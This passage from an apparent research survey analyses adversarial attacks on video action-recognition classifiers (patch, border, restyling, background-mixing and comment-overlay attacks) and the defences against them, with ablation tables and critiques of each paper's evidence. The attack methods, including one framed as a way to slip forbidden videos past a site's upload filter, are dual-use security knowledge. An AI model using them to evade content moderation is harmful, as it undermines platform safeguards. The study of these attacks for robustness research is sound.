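Wei and colleagues removed parts of AstFocus in tests on C3D with 20 HMDB-51 videos. They also replaced both agents with random choices, redrawn at every step.

| Version | Fooling rate | Mean queries | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attack, no agents | 73.3% | 3,662 | 6.37 |
| Patch agent only | 88.3% | 2,670 | 4.21 |
| Frame agent only | 93.3% | 2,757 | 4.53 |
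| Both agents, all rewards | 100% | 2,227 | 3.35 |
| Random patches and frames | 86.7% | 2,632 | 3.62 |
| Both agents, progress reward only | 76.7% | 3,780 | 3.62 |

Compared with the dense attack, the patch agent alone cuts queries by 27%, the frame agent alone by 25%, and the two together by 39%.

The version that chooses at random already cuts queries by 28%, which is about 72% of the full method's saving, and it achieves about 91% of the full method's reduction in MAP. Replacing the random choices with trained agents cuts the remaining queries by 15% and raises the fooling rate by 13 percentage points. With 20 videos, each counts for five points, so the 13-point gain amounts to two or three videos.

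It is odd that random patches help, because the argument about gradient shares implies that a random mask should not. One possible reason is that the mask changes at every step, so the attack can eventually reach most of the video. Another is that Wei and colleagues tuned the number of noise patterns per step with the agents switched on, and probably kept the same number for the dense baseline. Their reasoning implies that a dense search needs more patterns, so the baseline might have done better if it had been tuned separately.

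The last row is stronger evidence against learning from the model. Agents that received only the progress reward did worse than random choices and used slightly more queries than the dense attack. The improvement came from adding rewards based on rules about what a video looks like. The reward for object-like patches lowered the mean to 2,690 queries, and adding the two frame rewards lowered it to 2,227.

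A shortage of data may explain this. The agents start untrained on every new video, and 2,227 queries at about 60 per step give them roughly 37 steps to learn. No one has tested a version with the appearance rewards but without the progress reward, so it is unclear how much the model's feedback adds to the full attack.

On the 50 HMDB-51 test videos, the full attack fooled C3D 92% of the time and needed 3,628 queries. These figures are probably optimistic, because Wei and colleagues tuned the attack on small validation sets of the same kind.

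### Searching with labels alone

AstFocus can measure its progress from confidence scores. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker sees only the predicted label. Their attack, STDE, pastes rectangles from another video onto some of the frames and shrinks them as far as it can while keeping the label wrong. Pixels inside a rectangle can change by any amount, so the patches are plainly visible.

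STDE uses an evolutionary search over a pool of candidates, each of which specifies the rectangles and the frames that carry them. It makes a new candidate by combining the best one so far with differences between two others, then adding small random changes. The new candidate replaces the worst member of the pool only if it fools the model and scores better than that member. The score is mainly the patch area, with a bonus for patches that overlap from frame to frame. The attacker can compute the area without querying the model, so the search has a graded signal even though the model returns only a label.

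Jiang and colleagues tested STDE on C3D, Non-local and TPN, with one video from each class of UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. It fooled the models on every video, but its search starts from candidates that already fool them, so this result is less informative than the patch area. Untargeted patches covered 0.7% to 6.1% of the video after 1,800 to 2,798 queries on average. Targeted patches covered 7.0% to 26.1% after 2,700 to 8,310 queries.

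These query counts are lower than some of AstFocus's, despite the poorer feedback. However, a visible patch can change a label much more easily than a small bounded perturbation can.

TPA, a reinforcement-learning attack adapted from images and restricted to the same label-only feedback, fooled the models on only 56% to 74% of videos in untargeted tests. TPA was built for confidence scores, so this result reflects the label-only feedback more than reinforcement learning in general.

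Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that searches over rectangles but not frames. Adding the frame search reduced the patch area in targeted attacks by 10% to 62%. In untargeted attacks the effect was uneven, and on TPN with UCF-101 the area grew slightly, from 3.47% to 3.64%.

The content of the patch matters as well as its location. When Jiang and colleagues filled the rectangles with noise or a single colour, the search found no starting point for a targeted attack. A piece of a billiards video contains evidence for "billiards" wherever it is pasted, so we can't tell from STDE's results how much the choice of location helps.

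### Restyling segmented regions

*LocalStyleFool* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes regions that follow the outlines of objects in the frame. The attack divides the first frame into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network. It ranks the regions by a weighted sum of their area and Grad-CAM score, then tracks the top ones through the video. It changes each tracked region's colours and textures to resemble those of a region in another video. If the label has not flipped, it finishes with a black-box PGD search.

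The Grad-CAM score comes from a separate image classifier, ResNet-50, so the attacked model does not affect the choice. LocalStyleFool uses fixed regions, although it picks them with more modern tools than a saliency map. During restyling, it mostly optimises appearance, so that the video keeps its content, takes on the new style, looks realistic and stays consistent over time.

Cao and colleagues compared LocalStyleFool with StyleFool, an earlier attack that restyles the entire frame, on C3D, I3D and R3D. Both attacks always succeeded. LocalStyleFool used fewer queries in seven of the twelve settings and more in five, with differences ranging from 30% fewer to 20% more. On C3D with UCF-101, it averaged 3,575 queries for untargeted attacks and 70,425 for targeted ones, compared with 3,676 and 73,104 for StyleFool. Confining the change to a few regions therefore had no consistent effect on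 the number of queries.

It did make the videos look better. In a survey with 97 valid responses, people rated naturalness from 1 to 5:

| Videos rated | Naturalness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| STDE | 2.32 | 1.91 |
| StyleFool | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| LocalStyleFool | 3.45 | 3.65 |
| Clean videos | 3.60 | 3.92 |

Consistency here covers smoothness within and between frames. When respondents compared LocalStyleFool videos with clean ones, 34.0% judged only the LocalStyleFool video to be real, and 37.1% judged only the clean one to be real.

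Cao and colleagues also varied the ranking on 50 UCF-101 videos. Choosing regions by area alone raised the average number of queries by more than 12%. Choosing by Grad-CAM alone sometimes selected regions too small for the attack to work. They also tried random regions, but they describe the results as unnatural-looking and give no query count, so the most useful comparison is again missing.

Restyling flipped the label without any further search in 53% of untargeted attacks on average, and in 81.3% of those on R3D with Kinetics-700. Such a strong change often leaves little for a careful choice of region to improve.

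### Do the perturbed pixels show what is vulnerable?

Du, Liu and Yan (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation*, rely most on the model itself to choose which locations to change. Their attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. Its white-box version computes how much changing each part of the video would raise the score of the desired wrong label and lower the scores of the others. It picks the frame with the highest total, changes a few pixels there, and repeats. To save computation, it works with superpixels, groups of similar neighbouring pixels.

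The attack fooled the model on 100% of videos in three of four white-box settings, changing hundreds of pixels per video. In the fourth, C3D on HMDB-51, it fooled the model on 96% of videos and changed about 800 pixels, or 0.4% of the clip at C3D's usual input size. The reported MAP of 9.76 for this setting is probably an average over only the changed pixels. An average over the whole clip would be at most about 1, even if all 800 pixels changed by the maximum of 255.

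In the black-box version, the attack picks a key frame by showing the model one frame at a time and estimates the derivatives from queries. This version has to change thousands of pixels on C3D, which Du and colleagues attribute to inaccurate derivative estimates.

They argue that the changed positions show which frames, and which parts of them, are both important to the classifier and vulnerable. The white-box results support only the narrower claim that a small change at these positions adds evidence for one particular wrong label. A different target label would give a different map, and a different search might too, as the gap between the white-box and black-box versions suggests. Showing that a position matters to the original prediction would take a separate test, such as covering the pixels there and checking whether confidence in the correct label falls.

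### Do learned regions coincide with the foreground?

None of these papers measures how much its chosen regions overlap with a labelled foreground. Wei and colleagues show one example in which the AstFocus patches gradually move onto the foreground, and take this as a sign that the foreground is key to recognition. But the patch agent is rewarded for choosing object-like patches, so the patches would drift somewhat towards the foreground even if the classifier did not rely on the foreground.

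STDE has no such reward. Jiang and colleagues report its total patch area and the patch area inside the salient region, a measure they take from an earlier patch attack. These figures are the closest thing to a measure of overlap. If both areas are shares of the whole video, between 31% and 40% of STDE's patch area lies in the salient region.

That could be more or less than chance, depending on the size of the salient region, which they do not give. Their random-search baseline, Patch-RS, offers a rough estimate of chance. It failed on at least 93% of videos in every targeted setting, so its patches fairly represent placements that don't work. In each of those settings, the share of its patch area in the salient region was within four percentage points of STDE's. Patches that fool the model thus seem to overlap salient regions about as much as patches that don't. Salient regions are not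 quite the foreground, but this is the best available evidence on the question, and it gives no sign that a search not directed to salient regions prefers them.

### Which models the results rest on

All four studies include C3D alongside other convolutional networks, and Du and colleagues also include the recurrent LRCN. In 2025, *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues) still called C3D and I3D the "de-facto baselines" for testing robustness.

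Attack results on C3D are a poor predictor of results even on other convolutional networks. On UCF-101, AstFocus needed 4,224 queries against C3D and 1,138 against TSM. The order reverses on Kinetics-400, where it needed 1,055 queries against C3D and 2,416 against TSM.

None of the four studies tests an attack on a video transformer. Cao and colleagues reran STDE on models its designers had not used, I3D and R3D, but these are also convolutional. Results on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) tests an attack that is not confined to a region. Videos made to fool one convolutional network also fooled other convolutional networks 61% to 90% of the time, but fooled four transformers only 25% to 40% of the time. These figures measure transfer, so they don't show that attacking a transformer directly would be harder. They do suggest that the two kinds of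 network are sensitive to different changes, so the best regions to attack may also differ.

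## Can an attack succeed without touching the foreground?

An attack can succeed without touching the foreground, at least when it may make large, visible changes. In one experiment, adding a patterned border four pixels wide around the outside of the original picture cut a video classifier's accuracy from 85.95% to 2.05%. This result casts doubt on the premise behind salient-region attacks, which is that a classifier is weakest where the people and objects are. It doesn't refute that premise, because a border pixel can take any value, while most attacks on salient regions have to keep their changes small.

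### A border around the video

In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) consider an attacker who wants to upload forbidden videos past a site's filter without spoiling them for viewers. Their attack therefore keeps every original pixel and adds a thin border around each frame.

Training starts with a border of random colours. Each step puts the same border around every video in a batch, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the border's pixels, and changes the border in the direction that raises the loss. This repeats with new batches until the border converges. The result is universal, meaning that one border works for all videos, and it stays the same from frame to frame so that it doesn't flicker. Training needs the model's gradients, but the finished border needs no further optimisation. A border four pixels wide contains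 5,568 numbers, compared with 602,112 in a C3D-sized clip.

The attacked model was ResNeXt-101, a 3D convolutional network with 85.95% accuracy on UCF-101 without a border. The second column below is derived from the border widths.

| Border width (pixels) | Share of the enlarged frame | Accuracy, black border | Accuracy, random noise | Accuracy, adversarial border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 84.94% | 82.57% | 65.77% |
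| 2 | 6.8% | 84.73% | 80.53% | 22.12% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 84.75% | 81.11% | 9.45% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 84.59% | 79.74% | 2.05% |

A black border lowers accuracy by less than 1.5 points and random noise by about six at most, so the learned pattern causes nearly all of the drop. The attack also works without enlarging the frame. When Żołna and colleagues covered the outermost pixels of ImageNet images with a border of width 4, accuracy fell from 76.13% to 0.12%, compared with 0.1% when the border was added around the image.

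In their ImageNet examples, Grad-CAM highlights the main object before the attack and the border afterwards. An attacker guided by the clean image's map would have perturbed the object, yet perturbing the border was enough for the attack to succeed. There are only a few such examples, and none are from video.

### Patches in the corner of an image

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) attacked Inception v3 with a 42 × 42 patch covering about 2% of an ImageNet photograph. They put it near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object. The patch replaced the pixels beneath it, and the optimiser raised the score of a chosen label while lowering that of the current top label.

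They first made a separate patch for each image and allowed values outside the range of real pixels. The network gave the target label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, ranked it first in 91%, and gave some wrong label in 98%. Shifting a patch by a single pixel brought back the original label.

Patches trained on many images and positions were much more robust. They made the network rank the target label first in 74.1% of attempts when their values were restricted to real colours and they were placed in the bottom-right corner of 100 new images. Success varied widely with the target label. On images of bananas, the patch for "baseball" succeeded 98% of the time and the patch for "volcano" 6%. Karmon and colleagues suspect that labels with a distinctive overall structure, such as volcanoes, are harder to imitate in a small patch.

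Location probably still had some effect. With unrestricted values, the sturdier patches reached 90% confidence in the target label at 83% of positions on average, but in only 43% of attempts in the bottom-right corner, although the two tests may not be comparable. Even in the corner, the patches displaced the original label every time.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg also tested whether gradients could identify the patch as the cause of the error. They repeatedly adjusted all the pixels of a patched image to favour the original label until the network predicted it again, then added up the changes at each pixel. In some images, many of the changes fell inside the patch, but many also fell on the original object. In others, the patch hardly changed.

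This is compatible with the Grad-CAM maps of framed images, because the nudging test finds places where a small change would restore the label, and those need not be the places that caused the error. But anyone using this kind of gradient map to look for the patch would often miss it.

### Comments that scroll over the video

On some video sites, viewers' comments scroll across the picture. In *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned such comments into a black-box attack, reasoning that viewers are used to them and won't suspect anything.

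The attack overlays four white comments on the video, with text that an image-captioning model generates from the first frame. The comments move one pixel to the left per frame, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning picks the starting position and transparency of each. The agent is rewarded for lowering the confidence in the correct label and penalised if comments overlap. It tries 500 candidates at a time. If several succeed without overlapping comments, the attack keeps the one that covers the least of the salient region, so that people can still follow the video.

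The table compares the learned placements with random ones. The random version had as many attempts per video as the learned version used queries.

| Model and dataset | Fooling rate, learned | Fooling rate, random | Area covered, learned | Covered area that is salient, learned | Covered area that is salient, random | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 90.1% | 68.8% | 7.5% | 33% | 39% | 4,273 |
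| LRCN, UCF-101 | 99.5% | 97.4% | 5.5% | 18% | 33% | 1,673 |
| I3D-Slow, UCF-101 | 96.5% | 89.6% | 5.8% | 33% | 34% | 1,673 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 91.2% | 83.3% | 6.4% | 23% | 36% | 3,122 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 4.8% | 15% | 31% | 980 |
| I3D-Slow, HMDB-51 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 4.8% | 33% | 33% | 949 |

The two columns on salient area are based on the assumption that Chen and colleagues report both areas as shares of the whole video, but their wording is ambiguous. If so, at most about a third of the text lies in the salient region, the part that viewers watch. Because some of the text overlaps that region, this is not a pure background attack.

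On LRCN, however, more than four-fifths of the text lies outside the salient region, and the attack almost never fails. The overlap is low partly by design, because the attack picks the least intrusive of its successes and has more to pick from when the model is easily fooled. Even so, many successful placements mostly avoid the salient region. The random results also suggest this, but they come from hundreds or thousands of attempts per video, so they don't show that a typical placement works.

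### Why changes outside the foreground work

Attacks that leave the foreground untouched can succeed partly because convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, and a network such as ResNeXt-101 averages the filter responses over the whole clip before it scores the labels. A pattern that sets off the right filters can therefore add to a label's score from almost anywhere in the frame. On ImageNet, the classifier labelled most framed images "maypole", probably because a colourful border can resemble one. Some of the corner patches contain fur or eyes and look a little like a miniature of the target.

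Classifiers also use the scene as evidence. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses the term static bias for predictions that rely on cues such as background or objects rather than on the person's movement. This is called background bias when the background is the main influence. Datasets encourage background bias because, for example, skiing videos nearly always show snow.

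*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) measured this bias using videos in which a person from one action class appears against the background of another. Slow-Only, a convolutional video network, predicted the person's action in 11.71% of these videos and the background's action in 26.24%. When the choice was limited to five labels, the figures were 35.81% and 55.41%.

The bias varies widely between classes. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified the middle frame of each video. It predicted "presenting weather forecast" for 89.09% of the videos whose background came from that class, but never predicted "dancing ballet" for those with a ballet background.

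Zhou and colleagues also tested Slow-Only on videos showing only the segmented person. On a 50-class subset of Kinetics, its accuracy fell from 49.93% with the full video to 23.46%. The missing background may not explain the whole drop, because segmenting the person can also remove the objects that person is using. For this reason, *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) masks the background and objects separately. Zhou and colleagues give no accuracy for the reverse case, with the person removed and the scene left in place, so the swapped videos are the nearest substitute.

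Frame order seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the network I3D classified all the clean videos correctly before a defence shuffled their frames, and 97.7% of them afterwards. This is consistent with heavy use of static cues, though these may come from the person as well as the scene.

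If a classifier relies heavily on the scene to choose a label, changing the scene should often change the label. But a background attack can work even if the classifier doesn't rely on the scene, since adversarial framing succeeds while leaving the original scene intact.

### Borrowing another video's background

*Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (Li, Ni and Pang, 2025) presents BMTC, an attack that exploits scene cues directly. BMTC relies on transfer, meaning that the attacker optimises the perturbation on a surrogate model with known gradients and then uses it against other models.

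1. Take one video from each class, remove the people and action-related objects with a segmentation network, and keep one frame as the background for that class.
2. Fine-tune the surrogate so that it also recognises these backgrounds, each under a label of its own.
3. Let a network trained by reinforcement learning choose a background for each frame, and blend it in at a strength of 20%. The rewards favour backgrounds that mislead the surrogate, mislead other models, and stay similar from one frame to the next.
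4. Run PGD from the blended video, pushing the prediction towards the class of the borrowed background and keeping the gradients of neighbouring frames similar. No pixel may end more than 16 brightness steps from its original value.

The ablation on UCF-101 measures how often the perturbations fool models other than the surrogate. Each number below averages six published values, one per attacked network.

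| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PGD alone | 13.5% |
| PGD aimed at the background's class | 28.5% |
| PGD with blended backgrounds | 49.8% |
| PGD aimed at the background's class, with similar gradients across frames | 45.6% |
| Full attack without the similar-gradient term | 55.5% |
| Full attack without the reward for similar backgrounds | 61.4% |
| Full attack | 66.3% |

Blending in a background nearly quadruples the success rate of plain PGD, so material from other scenes helps transfer. But raising the blending strength from 20% to 40% lowered the success rate by 18 to 32 points, depending on the pair of models.

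The ablation gives little evidence about where to attack, because BMTC spreads the borrowed scene over the whole frame, including the person, and its PGD steps are dense. It's also unclear whether the borrowed material has to be a background, because no version blends in people or complete frames from another class.

Results on ImageNet suggest that much of the benefit comes from blending itself. Adding background blending to AdMix, an earlier attack that already mixes other images into the input, changed the success rate against other models by between −1.5 and +2.6 points. Adding it to MI-FGSM, which does no mixing, raised the rate by 5.6 to 11.2 points. The video attack also has an advantage over a pure transfer attack, because one of its rewards uses the outputs of target models.

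BMTC carries over to video transformers. Perturbations made on convolutional networks fooled four transformers on 58% to 73% of Kinetics-400 videos, compared with 32% to 51% for Temporal Translation, an earlier transfer attack. Plinskiy and colleagues include BMTC in VCR-Bench, but their tables give no separate result for it, so the paper provides no independent check on these numbers.

### Where viewers look

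Human attention supplies a different reason to attack the background. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, argue that an adversarial image needn't be imperceptible as long as nobody finds it suspicious, and that people are less suspicious of changes in places they pay little attention to. Their attack on image classifiers therefore has a small bound for the foreground and a larger one for the background:

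maximise L(F(x + δ), y) + λ S(x + δ) subject to ‖δ_fg‖ ≤ ε_fg and ‖δ_bg‖ ≤ ε_bg.

Here δ_fg and δ_bg are the parts of the perturbation inside and outside the foreground. S is the share of viewers' gaze that DeepGaze II, a model of where people look, predicts will still fall on the foreground after the attack. λ is the weight placed on keeping the background inconspicuous.

Tong and colleagues tested this on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a network adversarially trained against PGD with a Euclidean bound of 2. When the attack's bound was 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background, accuracy fell below 10%. The share of predicted gaze on the foreground mostly stayed above 90%, and moderately increasing λ raised it further while weakening the attack only slightly.

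They also argue that a photograph of bears is still recognisable as bears when the background is heavily distorted, whereas the same distortion on the animals makes the true label doubtful. The same should hold for most action videos, where the person's movement defines the action.

If this is right, saliency masks put the perturbation where viewers are most likely to notice it. The heuristic attack of Wei and colleagues, for instance, makes larger changes per pixel in those regions. But the evidence comes from a gaze model rather than human viewers, and from still images rather than video. A flickering background might draw attention in a video even if each frame looks harmless.

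### Large changes and small ones

Most of these results do not show that the background is as efficient a target as the foreground when both have the same small bound. The pixels of a border or patch can take any value, the comments blend white into the video at about half strength or more, and the dual-bound attack sets a bound ten times as large for the background as for the foreground.

The first-order formula for the loss gives an idea of how much the bound matters. Suppose a border replaces the outer 13% of a frame, its pixels are as sensitive as the average pixel, and each value moves 128 brightness steps in the most harmful direction. Relative to a dense attack with a bound of 8, the rise in loss is about

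0.13 × 128 / 8 ≈ 2.

The border has twice the effect of the dense attack, and would match it even if its pixels were only half as sensitive as average. With a bound of 8, the same border would have 13% of the dense attack's effect. These figures are only illustrative, because the loss is far from linear over changes this large and a universal border can't follow each video's gradient. Still, a visible border's success is compatible with a background much less sensitive than the foreground.

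The image experiment by Dai and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two regions under an equal perturbation bound. Their search succeeded less often outside the salient region than inside it, but it still succeeded on 78.2% of images outside, so a small perturbation does not have to touch the main object. The gap could be narrower for action recognition, where the scene provides more of the evidence, or wider for classes that depend on movement.

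### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would attack the same correctly classified videos in the foreground and in the background, using the same small perturbation bound, frames and number of pixels. The foreground mask should come from checked outlines of the people and the objects they use, since a saliency map may miss both. The background mask could be the same outline shifted to an empty part of the frame. This would match the area, shape and movement, but it would rule out videos in which the person fills the frame.

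The attack can be masked PGD, which *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) already applies to images. With white-box access, differences in query budgets would not affect the comparison. The step size would need to be tuned separately for each region, because Kinfu and Vidal found in their tests that PGD on video was sensitive to it.

The most useful result for each video would be the smallest perturbation bound that flips the label. If both attacks nearly always succeed at a given bound, their success rates can hide a large difference between them. Targeted and untargeted attacks need separate results because the best region to perturb may differ.

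Breaking the results down by class could also help explain why background attacks work. If they work because classifiers rely on the scene, the attacks should need the smallest changes for classes with strong background bias, such as presenting a weather forecast. If they work because the network averages evidence from every position, background bias should matter much less.

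## Do defences hold when the perturbation is confined to part of the frame?

Defences trained against small dense perturbations mostly fail against a large change in a small area. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, trained a network on dense PGD examples that changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps. The network classified 49.0% of test videos correctly under the same attack, but only 5.0% when the attack could repaint a rectangle in each frame and 0.6% when it could repaint the border. Training on confined attacks helps considerably, but defences that act at test time have hardly been tested against them.

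### Two bounds, two sets of videos

A dense bound lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while a mask lets the attacker change only the pixels inside it, but by any amount. Neither set of allowed videos contains the other. A white sticker on a dark wall might change pixels by about 200 intensity levels, which a dense bound of 4 forbids, while dense noise changes pixels outside the mask. Adversarial training on dense examples therefore does not train the network to classify videos with the sticker correctly.

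A defence that withstood every dense perturbation within ε would also withstand any masked perturbation within ε, because a masked perturbation is also a valid dense one. This protection no longer applies if the attacker exceeds ε to make up for the smaller area.

Lo and Patel's four attacks all run PGD on 40-frame clips at 112 × 112 pixels, and each confines the perturbation to a different mask. The areas and the last column in the table below follow from their settings.

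| Attack | Share of each frame | Bound (brightness steps) | Largest possible average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense PGD | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Rectangle, 30 × 30 pixels | 7.2% | 255 | 18.3 |
| Border, 10 pixels wide | 32.5% | 255 | 82.9 |
| Scattered pixels, 100 per frame | 0.8% | 255 | 2.0 |

If all pixels were equally sensitive, the last column would be roughly proportional to how much each attack can raise the loss. This border favours the attacker because it covers nearly a third of the frame.

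### Training on one attack and testing on the others

Lo and Patel trained a separate copy of 3D ResNeXt-101 on each attack. These are the accuracies on UCF-101, in per cent:

| Trained on | Clean | Dense PGD | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Dense PGD | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 |
| Rectangle | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
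| Border | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Scattered pixels | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 |

Training on dense PGD protects well against perturbations of scattered pixels, even though each of those pixels may change by more than 60 times the training bound. Lo and Patel attribute this to the similar distributions of the two perturbations. A simpler possible explanation is that, averaged over all pixels, the 100-pixel attack allows only half as much change as the training perturbations. The experiment doesn't test the two explanations separately.

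Training a network against rectangular perturbations also protects it against border perturbations, but not the reverse. The border is always in the same place, so a network can learn to ignore the outer ten pixels, whereas a rectangle can appear anywhere. Consistent with this, the border-trained network's accuracy under border attack is 80.5%, close to its clean accuracy. Training only on perturbations of the person might similarly leave the rest of the frame vulnerable, though nobody seems to have tested this.

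The 69.0% for rectangles probably overstates how well the defence holds. The original image attack searches for the location with the highest loss, but Lo and Patel put the rectangle at a random position in each frame to save computation. An attacker who chose the position should do better.

### Separate statistics for each kind of attack

The usual remedy is to train on several attacks at once, but this tends to lower accuracy on clean videos. Lo and Patel blame batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal features using averages and variances estimated during training. Clean, noisy and patched videos produce different statistics, so one shared estimate fits none of them well.

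The MultiBN defence keeps three sets of statistics in every batch-normalisation layer, one each for clean videos, videos with dense PGD perturbations and videos with adversarial rectangles. The three types share all other weights. A smaller network, the selector, predicts the type of each input video, and each layer weights its three outputs by that prediction. Training excludes border and scattered-pixel attacks, which are used to test the defence against unforeseen attacks.

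On UCF-101, MultiBN's accuracy was 74.2% on clean videos, 44.6% under dense PGD, 58.6% under rectangles, 44.3% under borders and 53.7% under scattered pixels. It classified 34.8% of the videos correctly in all five conditions, compared with 17.3% for a network trained on the same mix with one set of batch-norm statistics. That network's accuracy under borders was only 18.5%. The benefit was much smaller on HMDB-51, where MultiBN's accuracy was 51.1% on clean videos and 7.8% under borders.

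The defence depends heavily on the selector choosing the right set of statistics. Under the rectangle attack, the network classified 65.6% of videos correctly with the rectangle statistics and 7.7% with the dense-PGD statistics. When Lo and Patel picked the right set by hand, accuracy rose to 83.7% on clean videos and 57.0% under the border attack.

They did let the attacker adapt. The attacks in these tests use the gradients of the whole system, including the selector, and a further attack maximises

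L(label) + λ L(selector),

so that it also rewards misleading the selector. No value of λ did better than attacking the label alone.

This result is encouraging, but the main tests used only five PGD steps. Kinfu and Vidal call the attacks weak and note that results against stronger ones are missing. Lo and Patel did vary the number of steps, and MultiBN still outperformed the networks they compared it with.

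In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked networks in which a small router sends each clip to one of several sub-networks. An adversarially trained network kept more than 42% accuracy when PGD targeted the router. An attack that also steered clips towards the sub-network with the lowest router confidence did nearly 24% better than PGD. MultiBN's selector has a similar job, so a better-designed attack on it might succeed even though adding a term to the loss failed.

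### Adversarial training with tuned attacks

Kinfu and Vidal varied the bound and step size of PGD during training, then tested each network against PGD with the attack's step size tuned for maximum damage. They also used 3D ResNeXt-101 and UCF-101. Accuracies are again in per cent and bounds in brightness steps.

| Training | Clean | Attacked, bound 4 | Attacked, bound 8 | Attacked, bound 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
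| Clean videos only | 92.3 | 2.65 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Bound 8, most damaging step size | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 9.39 |
| Bound 8, step size 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 10.6 |
| Bound 4, step size 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 10.4 |
| Bound rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 17.2 |
| Bound 8, with a cleaning network | 81.1 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 51.3 |

Training on the most damaging attack gave the worst clean accuracy and, at bounds of 4 and 8, the worst accuracy under attack among the adversarially trained networks. Raising the bound gradually worked better. The last row adds a generative network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Its figures look far better, but the attacks did not account for this network, so the results are little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows all of it.

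To defend against confined attacks, Kinfu and Vidal trained on a mixture of random patches, borders and attacks on the frames with the highest saliency scores. During training, they shifted the mixture towards whichever attacks were causing the highest loss. They tested on 100 videos, and each result under attack is an average over three parameter settings.

| Defence | No attack | Random patch | Border | Salient frames, one at a time |
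|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Video compression | 92.6 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Training on the mixture | 92.6 | 67.5 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Cleaning network | 92.7 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| Training and cleaning together | 79.3 | 81.9 | 86.6 | 86.3 |

The bottom row cannot show true worst-case accuracy, because the attacks raised accuracy by 2.6 to 7.3 points over clean videos. An attacker can always leave a video unchanged, so worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy. The attacks presumably did not account for the cleaning network.

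Training on the mixture is the most credible defence here, because it has no separate cleaning step that an attack might fail to account for. It also preserved clean accuracy, whereas the same adaptive method trained on dense attacks of varying size had a clean accuracy of only 54.5% on the full test set. Lo and Patel's results show a milder version of this pattern, with clean accuracy falling less when the training attacks were confined than when they were dense.

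But the network had trained on every attack in the table. Against flickering, an attack it had not trained on that shifts the colour of whole frames, accuracy rose only from 42.3% without a defence to 53.1% with one. How the network would handle an unfamiliar attack confined to part of the frame is therefore hard to predict.

### Comparing a frame with its neighbours

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect attacked videos. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) relies on neighbouring frames normally looking alike. Its detector estimates optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame. It shifts the earlier frame accordingly to make a pseudo-frame, then runs the model on both this and the real frame. Very different outputs suggest an attack.

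For action recognition, Xiao and colleagues replaced every frame in the clip and measured how much the label probabilities changed. This method requires a model that scores each frame, so they used an image network followed by a recurrent layer.

A confined perturbation should be easy to detect if it breaks the local motion. If a patch appears in one frame but not in the one before, or jumps around as Lo and Patel's rectangles do, the pseudo-frame lacks the patch or has it in the wrong place, and the model's output may change.

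A patch that follows an object should be much harder to detect. The estimated flow carries the patch along with the object, so the pseudo-frame can fool the model too. A printed texture attached to a real object moves this way automatically. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026), for example, reports that its physical attack on action-recognition models stays effective along camera paths absent from the attack's training. A fixed border should also escape detection, because it looks the same in both frames.

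AdvIT may still detect a perturbation confined to a few pixels because it compares the model's outputs. Even a tiny patch can produce a large difference if it flips the label in only one of the two versions it compares. A detector that averaged pixel differences would have more trouble, because 100 scattered pixels can change a frame's average by only 2 steps. Smaller patches can also require more queries from the attacker. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), patches of 5 × 5 pixels needed more queries than patches of 13 × 13.

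*Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) argues that a sparse pattern may be more noticeable to people and to detectors that examine single images. Its attack therefore adds one constant colour offset to each whole frame.

Xiao and colleagues report detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames across several tasks. Their action-recognition attack perturbs only selected frames, so it should be one of the easier attacks to detect. Detection became harder as the changes grew, at least for object detectors. When each frame was compared with one earlier frame, AUROC fell from 98.3% at a bound of 2 steps to 83.5% at a bound of 32. Using five earlier frames raised AUROC at the larger bound to 95.15%. Patch attacks often change pixels by far more than 32 steps.

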